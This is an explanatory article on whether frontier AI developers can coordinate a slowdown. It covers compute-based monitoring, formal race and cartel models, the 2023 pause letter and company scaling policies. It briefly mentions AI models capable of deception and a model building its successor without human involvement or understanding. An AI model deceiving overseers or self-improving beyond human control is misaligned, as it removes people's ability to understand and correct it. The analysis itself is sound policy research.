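# Can Many AI Developers Be Made to Slow Down? Agreements, Monitoring of Training Runs and Legal Bans

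## What a slowdown would have to control

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A small number of companies train them, most in the United States and some in China. Since 2023, people inside and outside those companies have argued over whether development should slow down. They also disagree about whether a slowdown is possible, which worries even those who want one, because several companies and states build frontier AI and none wants to slow down alone, though each may prefer a slower pace.

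In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American developer, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all agreed that some slowing or oversight was needed, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a Chinese news report on the American debate. Amodei also told CBS that every side has an incentive to get ahead, and that he did not know whether a common speed limit was possible. President Trump opposed slowing the same day, saying that the United States leads China and should stay ahead. David Sacks, who had overseen AI policy for Trump, replied that if Anthropic and OpenAI really think their models are dangerous, they can slow down on their own.

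Few people in the industry see slowing down alone as a realistic option. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on chips, and expects AI to do the job as well as he does within six months to a year. He continues anyway, writing in a post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that if he held back, "other companies' models would develop all the same". Anthropic does not appear to be holding back either. Two months after Amodei's appeal, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before.

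### Agreement, visibility and legal force

For a slowdown to last, developers must agree to it and keep to it, others must be able to see when someone breaks it, and a ban must have legal force.

Keeping an agreement is hard because whoever breaks it gets the gain, while everyone shares the added risk. If companies suspect each other of cutting corners, each has a reason to do the same, and the result is what Amodei and many others call a race to the bottom. In formal models of such a race, adding more teams can raise the danger.

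An agreement rests on trust alone unless its parties can check whether the others are complying. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work inside laboratories and data centres, question staff and examine hardware could make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as an aeroplane taking off in view of air-traffic control. The comparison holds for sites that inspectors already know about, but it is less reassuring for undeclared ones.

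Legal force determines what happens after someone notices a breach. Amodei proposes that outside assessors work inside AI companies with access close to an employee's, and cites the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent. The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An assessor invited in by a company can report a breach but do nothing more. Enforcement is harder between states because no court can compel both the United States and China. Monitoring would therefore have to secure much of the compliance that penalties secure domestically. Each government would stay in the agreement for as long as it could see the other doing so.

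### How a frontier model is made

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted by computation until the model performs well. Most of this adjustment has traditionally happened in pretraining, when the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one. After every batch, an algorithm calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly to reduce them. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out work.

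These stages overlap. Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the enormous number of attempts it requires, and companies also use finished models to help build the next ones. A rule that covers only pretraining therefore leaves much of AI development unrestricted.

A government could in principle limit any of the six inputs to AI development: chips, electricity, data, researchers, algorithms, and research done by AI models.

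Data is hard to control because anyone can copy it, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employer or country. Algorithms are harder still to control, since a published idea cannot be made secret again. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given capability, which weakens limits on other inputs. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity, which can be measured, but a power meter cannot distinguish an AI training run from other heavy computing.

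AI's own research labour has become important only recently. Amodei holds that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls for a speed limit on this process. The limit is hard to set because AI's role can range widely, as a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) shows. AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A workable rule has to draw a line somewhere between the two.

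### Why chips became the target

Most proposals begin with chips. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) named energy, talent and compute (the computing work or capacity used to build or run AI) as the inputs to frontier AI, and described access to advanced chips and the tools for making them as the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since limits on chip exports hold back its Chinese competitors. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects powerful AI built under present conditions to kill everyone and wants an international halt, also targets chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres never train AI and the supply chain for advanced chips has narrow bottlenecks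 that make it easier to secure.

Export controls use this bottleneck to deny chips to one side so that the other stays ahead. A slowdown would have to use it to limit what both sides do with chips they already own, which would require knowing how the chips are being used as well as where they are.

Chips have a further attraction for anyone drafting a rule: the computing that a training run consumes is a number, and engineers can estimate it in advance. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The usual approximation for pretraining is

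training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the active parameters.

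Take a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters (500 billion) and 3.3 × 10¹³ training tokens (33 trillion):

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a single chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 70 million hours. A developer with 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips would need up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

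Large training runs look controllable because few organisations own 100,000 such chips, and that many are hard to hide. But a developer could use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. A developer could also divide the work among several sites, and MIRI warns that watching only the largest data centres encourages would-be cheaters to spread a run over many smaller ones.

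MIRI also calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The formula covers pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal. It also doesn't account for the quality of the algorithm. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a fixed FLOP limit becomes half as strict. And most chips that run AI can also train it, so an inspector who has only counted the chips cannot tell whether an owner is using a cluster only for inference, as claimed.

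### Pause, pacing, duty, prohibition

People use "slowdown" for measures that would treat the run in this example differently. A pause would bar the developer from starting it until a set date or until some condition was met. Pacing would let the developer go ahead but limit the rate of progress. A threshold duty would leave the run legal but, because of its size, impose obligations such as notifying a regulator, as some existing laws do. A prohibition would make the run a crime or a breach of treaty whenever it took place.

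Amodei wants companies to pace development by taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He says this does not mean halting training, and he calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on which activities stop. Lifland considers it a minor measure to delay one pretraining run by a few weeks while all other research continues, because most of the work that leads to more capable models would go on.

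The measures also differ in how much checking they need. A reporting duty is a small burden on a company, so most will comply, and a regulator can start from their filings. A prohibition takes away something worth billions, which gives violators a strong reason to hide. Pacing requires someone to judge whether a company's safety work was good enough, which can't be determined by counting chips.

### Who is at the frontier, and how far apart

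In December 2026 three American companies make the strongest public models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Musk's xAI also trains large models. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The Chinese group has grown quickly. In early 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. By July 2026 Moonshot, a different company from the one Amodei had in mind, was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). The economics blog Noahpinion says that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 seemed to bring China close, but still puts the United States ahead in models, compute and revenue.

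Amodei estimates that the American companies are a few months apart and that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Independent data from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single capability index, are fairly consistent with his estimate. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest model in that comparison appears to date from December 2025, so it provides little evidence about Kimi K3 and its successors.

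For 2026 the evidence is indirect. The best open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and late May. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap would be seven months. The frontier may have advanced faster in 2026, or the irregular timing of releases may distort the estimate. Either way, an error of a few months is large relative to a gap of four to seven months.

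The gap looks even smaller by other measures. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the top American and Chinese models are 2.7% apart in performance. This difference in scores does not convert directly into time, because the last few points on a test can take as long to gain as all the rest.

The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that a gap measured in months can mean either the time since the leader was where the follower is now or the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Epoch AI measures the first, but a country considering a slowdown needs to know the second. That time will be longer if the follower has fewer chips, and longer still if it has been learning from the leader's models and the leader stops releasing new ones.

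These months matter because many people treat the lead as the limit on how much a country can slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over China. Bauschard doubts that a lead in benchmark scores amounts to a lead in anything that would decide a conflict, since so much also depends on factories, energy and supply chains. *America First* starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and considers whether the country could therefore set the pace of progress without China's agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's November essay as treating the American advantage as large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

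Whether the American lead is large enough depends on how long the precautions take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei writes in his September essay that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. But he puts China only 6 to 12 months behind, so on his own figures the United States could not slow down for that long alone and stay ahead unless it first widened the gap. He does want tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, which could widen it.

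## A race model with two, five and ten teams

The further ahead a team is in an AI race, the more careful it can be. The best-known formal model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice*, where Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety each of several teams would give up to be the first to build a very powerful AI.

### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which stands for its skill and resources. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds the AI, which succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

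Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The teams may know nothing about capabilities, not even their own. They may know only their own (private information) or everyone's (public information). For each condition, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

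Under public information only the leader and the runner-up matter. Call the gap between their capabilities d, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s − d, and a win at that level is worth about s − d to it. If it holds back, the leader wins with safety s and the runner-up can expect (1 − e)s. Racing therefore pays the runner-up when

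s − d > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > d/e.

So the leader can hold its safety at d/e, where d is the gap and e is the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.6.

The remaining step is the size of a typical gap. If n points fall at random on a line from 0 to 1, they cut it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the top two are on average 1/(n + 1) apart. With µ = 1 and e = 1 the leader's safety equals the gap, and the expected risk is 1 − 1/(n + 1). That is 67% for two teams, 83% for five and 91% for ten, which matches the general formula in Armstrong and colleagues. Their formulas also give the risk under the other conditions, again with capabilities between 0 and 1:

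| What each team knows | Enmity | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% | 82% |

Much of the harm comes from the first few extra teams. Lower enmity helps more when there are few teams. Under public information, halving enmity lowers the risk by 25 points with two teams but only 9 with ten. This matters for any plan that relies on goodwill, because more competitors keep entering as the cost of reaching a given capability falls.

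These percentages depend on µ, which measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. Nobody knows its value for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 and precautions still lowered a team's score by at most 1, the public-information risk at full enmity would fall to 23%, 45% and 65% for two, five and ten teams.

### Where extra teams and extra knowledge help

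In the model, more teams mean more danger when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and when they know everybody's. Under private information, where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger. A team then takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 6, the formula gives a risk of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, but 3.8% for ten. This is only slightly reassuring, since at that level of enmity five teams become safer than two only once the risk is already down to about 5%.

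The race is at least as safe when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, as when teams know more. At full enmity, private information (each team knows only its own capability) is at least as safe as public information (each team knows everyone's). At lower enmity, public information can be safer, as the last two rows of the table show. These results complicate the case for monitoring AI companies, because monitoring reveals to rivals how close they are.

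Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the result depends on how much luck is involved. In their model, two states compete, and the one with the higher score (again capability minus safety) is more likely, but not certain, to win. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning; at 50, it gives more than 99%. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

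More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by more. Public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high, which means above 6 in the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. When information is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Their example of harm from openness is the public launch of Sputnik, which set off the space race between two close rivals. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

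Their model also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. That seems closer to frontier AI, where every company runs its own risky systems.

### When a rule would help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a long series of rounds. Teams earn something each round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. Teams that skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns most.

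When the prize is large and near, regulation helps only in a middle range of risk. If corner-cutters move 1.5 times as fast, that range runs from a 33% to a 78% probability of a setback. Within it, all teams would do better by being safe, but they end up cutting corners. Above it, teams choose safety without regulation. Below it, they earn more on average if they all cut corners, so a safety rule makes them worse off. Adding teams raises the upper limit until there is no level of risk at which teams choose safety on their own, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one corner-cutter, who then wins.

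The lower limit may be too high, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everyone else. If a failure could hurt millions of outsiders, a rule would be worth having at much lower probabilities than 33%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how fast to develop AI by deciding how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe anywhere destroys every company's stake. With three companies, each spends half its compute this way, the critical period of development lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. If the companies all followed the same rule, chosen to maximise their joint profit,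 the critical period would lengthen to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the comparisons are informative. Like the older model, they show risk rising with the number of companies, even though Gan assumes that, at a given pace, the industry's total risk does not depend on that number. The increase comes entirely from incentives. The size of the advantage from a head start matters here too. If it improved a company's odds half as much, the chance of catastrophe with three companies would fall to 49%.

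### Keeping a bargain without an enforcer

So far nobody has been able to make a deal. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this case for racing and then disputes it, arguing that racing adds so much risk, and makes the opponent so much more likely to race, that it is not in a country's own interest. If that is right, persuading governments of this matters more than policing them. A party that still expects to gain from racing may hold back if others could retaliate later.

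Price-fixing is the textbook case. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and buyers always choose the cheapest. At the agreed price the firms share a profit of 1 per round, so each gets 1/n. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole 1 for a single round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything again. Let δ be the value a firm puts today on one unit of profit in the next round. Keeping the agreement is worth

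(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + ...) = (1/n) / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as cheating, which earns a profit of 1, when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. The agreement is harder to keep with more firms because each gets a smaller share of the profit from keeping it, while the profit from cheating stays the same.

Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that there will be no next round. Even a cartel of ten perfectly patient firms fails if the market has more than a 10% chance of vanishing each round. Slow detection also makes cartels harder to sustain. If the other firms need two rounds to notice cheating, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/n, and the thresholds for two, five and ten firms rise to about 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95.

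A race with a decisive finish weakens all of this, because retaliation deters only if there is a later round in which it hurts. A company that could break an agreement and reach a commanding position before anyone responded would not have to fear a price war, and it would gain the whole prize instead of one round's profit. The belief that the finish is close also lowers δ, so the agreement is weakest just when the most powerful systems are about to arrive.

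Han and colleagues tested a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games. In a race of 100 rounds, with a final prize of 10,000 and 4 to share in each round, it lost to always cutting corners when the risk of a setback was 60%. It did well only when the race was so long that the income from the rounds outweighed the prize.

Without a finish line, the prospects improve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability runs ahead of it, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that sums up how costly racing is. If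 α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, the boundaries are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, pacing along with safety cannot last, because either firm would do better to race. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, always racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never does. In the middle range, a simple threat is enough to sustain pacing. Both firms pace until one deviates, and then both race for good.

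This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but it covers only two firms, which care about danger only insofar as it reduces their own profits. It also assumes that each firm can see the other's capabilities. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models for a fixed time before release, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm that cheated could build a lasting lead before its rival noticed. If the risk is high enough, pacing can be sustained however long the delay, but in part of the middle range of risk it fails once the delay exceeds a certain length.

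Monitoring can therefore make an unregulated race between close rivals worse, even though an agreement needs it. If companies or states reveal their capabilities before they have agreed on anything, they may only learn how little safety they must give up to overtake each other.

A bargain can also reward restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so the laggard has something to lose by cheating. It is less clear what the parties would trade with five companies a few months apart, rather than one leader and one laggard.

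### Two sellers, four sellers

Economists have tested how the number of firms affects their behaviour by paying people to act as firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms in the same set-up. In these Cournot markets, each player chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The players' combined profit is highest when their total output is only what a monopolist would produce, but each is tempted to sell more.

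In the standard Cournot model, with a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, total output at the Nash equilibrium is 2n/(n + 1) times the monopoly level, or 1.33 times for two firms, 1.5 for three, 1.6 for four and 1.67 for five. Output below the equilibrium means the players are colluding to some degree.

Huck and colleagues found some collusion in markets with two firms. Markets with three firms tended to produce about the equilibrium amount. Those with four or five were never collusive and typically produced that amount or more.

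Playing for longer does not seem to help larger groups collude. Other researchers had found that markets which looked very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods slowly became collusive when play continued for 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result with two firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the equilibrium.

These results fit the cartel formula, but they apply only in part to AI. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later studies that found more collusion in smaller groups, mostly in versions where players could not talk to or punish one another. AI companies can talk, and governments can sign treaties and send inspectors. AI developers also face a common danger, which gives them a reason for restraint that laboratory sellers lack. On the other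 hand, no seller in these markets could win outright, as an AI developer might. The experiments support the claim that four or five parties will rarely restrain themselves without negotiating, but they do not show whether negotiation would succeed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the subject, though it used only pairs. The 338 participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the risk that the winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

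The preregistered tests found no effects. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. Because this analysis came after the main tests had failed, its results need to be replicated, but they suggest that a rival's position affects a racer more than warnings about danger do.

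Nobody appears to have run this race with larger groups of people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran it with AI models as players, in groups of up to five, and found no consistent effect of group size. Some of the models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so the result is weak evidence about how companies would behave.

### The race to the top

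Amodei has long held a more hopeful view of competition, which he calls a race to the top. In this view, when a company adopts a good safety practice, employees, customers and governments come to expect it, and rivals copy it so as not to look worse. Something like this has happened with published safety policies, which spread from one AI company to others.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not allow for this, because it assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If safety reduces speed by only half as much, the leader can be twice as safe for a given gap. With full enmity and public information, the risk then falls from 67%, 83% and 91% with two, five and ten teams to 42%, 67% and 82%. Halving enmity has exactly the same effect, and again the change helps least when there are many teams. If safety does not slow teams down, or wins enough customers to make up for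 the lost speed, every team chooses full safety and the number of teams no longer affects the risk.

So the argument is sound for precautions that also make a better product. An AI model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Slowing down is different because it requires a company to give up time. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. But the companies also race harder, raising the share they devote to capabilities from 50% to 75%, because better safety practice makes speed less frightening.

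A firm can still set an example by slowing down if its rivals are disposed to follow. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a profit-maximising firm will not slow down if it expects its rival to keep racing. The experiment with pairs gives some support to the idea that rivals will follow, since participants were also more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had chosen it.

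One company's slowdown has less influence on its rivals when there are more of them. When one company in Gan's model slows slightly, its rivals slow as well only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each company keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of companies. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, with five more than 15 times, and with ten more than 80 times. Below those levels, the rivals speed up. If one of three companies slows by a larger amount, the other two do slow down, but not by as much.

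## The 2023 pause letter and companies' promises to stop

The first prominent request for AI companies to stop together came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, but it gave no method for verifying a pause. It also said governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

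The nonprofit Future of Life Institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its request was narrow. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market.

The letter has 31,810 signatures. According to The Decoder, the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind. Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the image-model company Stability AI, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who would have had to carry out the pause, did not.

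No leading developer announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he did not describe this as a pause, and outsiders cannot tell a deliberate stop from an ordinary gap between large training runs.

The companies did do more testing and some organising. In their September 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett report that Anthropic let an outside group, ARC Evals, test Claude 2 for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023.

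### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei now wants a slower pace but still thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

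Defenders of the letter can reply that it called for more than laboratory research, and that the other work doesn't require a dangerous model to study. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. It also wanted governments to speed up work on regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

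Later events give this reply some support. Anthropic (2026) itself complained that governments had moved slowly on AI safety while capabilities advanced rapidly. Still, six months would not have been long enough to build those institutions, and rules written in 2023 might have aimed at the wrong dangers. Amodei's argument casts more doubt on whether an early pause would have helped research than on whether it would have helped politically.

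### Promises by single companies

On 19 September 2023, three days before the letter's proposed six-month pause would have ended, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Instead of setting a fixed date, the policy said Anthropic would stop if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, before the stricter safeguards required at that level were ready. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's ability to comply with the policy.

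A conditional promise to pause is easier to make than an unconditional one, because a company expects never to have to stop if its safety work keeps up. Conditional pauses also had wide support among experts. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic mainly hoped that staff would complete safeguards because they saw them as a requirement for launching a model, that other companies would adopt similar policies, and that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade rivals and governments to act as well. The company had defined the first levels in detail but left the higher ones largely blank, expecting to fill them in later.

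The second hope came true fairly quickly. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It described the framework's central thesis as the need to use scientific evidence to work out in advance whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. Fortune (2025) reports that the company promised at the time not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework that allowed for pausing development if a model reached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready.

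That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the same commitments. Each promised to publish its own framework, define the risks it considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep those risks below its thresholds. The signatories included the leading American developers and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In February 2025, before the follow-up summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and cited its Preparedness Framework as its way of managing frontier risk.

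The Seoul commitments are the closest the industry has come to a general promise to stop. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. If one company found a danger, the others did not have to do anything.

### How the promises came to depend on rivals

In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework and noted that its adherence might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protections. Two months later OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself if another developer developed or released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

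OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the level of risk in the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. To lower them, it must first rigorously confirm that the rival has made such a release, then judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a shorter announcement of the same revision, the wording is "we may adjust our requirements".

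These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the last one ties its standard to that of the least careful frontier developer. It requires OpenAI to be more protective than that developer without specifying by how much. If several companies adopted the same condition, one developer with no safeguards could lower the standard for all of them.

Anthropic made a larger change when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable and included a commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

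Anthropic calls this a collective action problem because, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It weakened the promise expecting this situation, which it acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the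 research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

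The most likely situation falls between these two. Neither commitment applies when several companies are a few months apart and at least one is careless, or when Anthropic cannot tell whether this is so. This is close to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so whenever it sees fit, but rivals cannot rely on this as they could on a promise.

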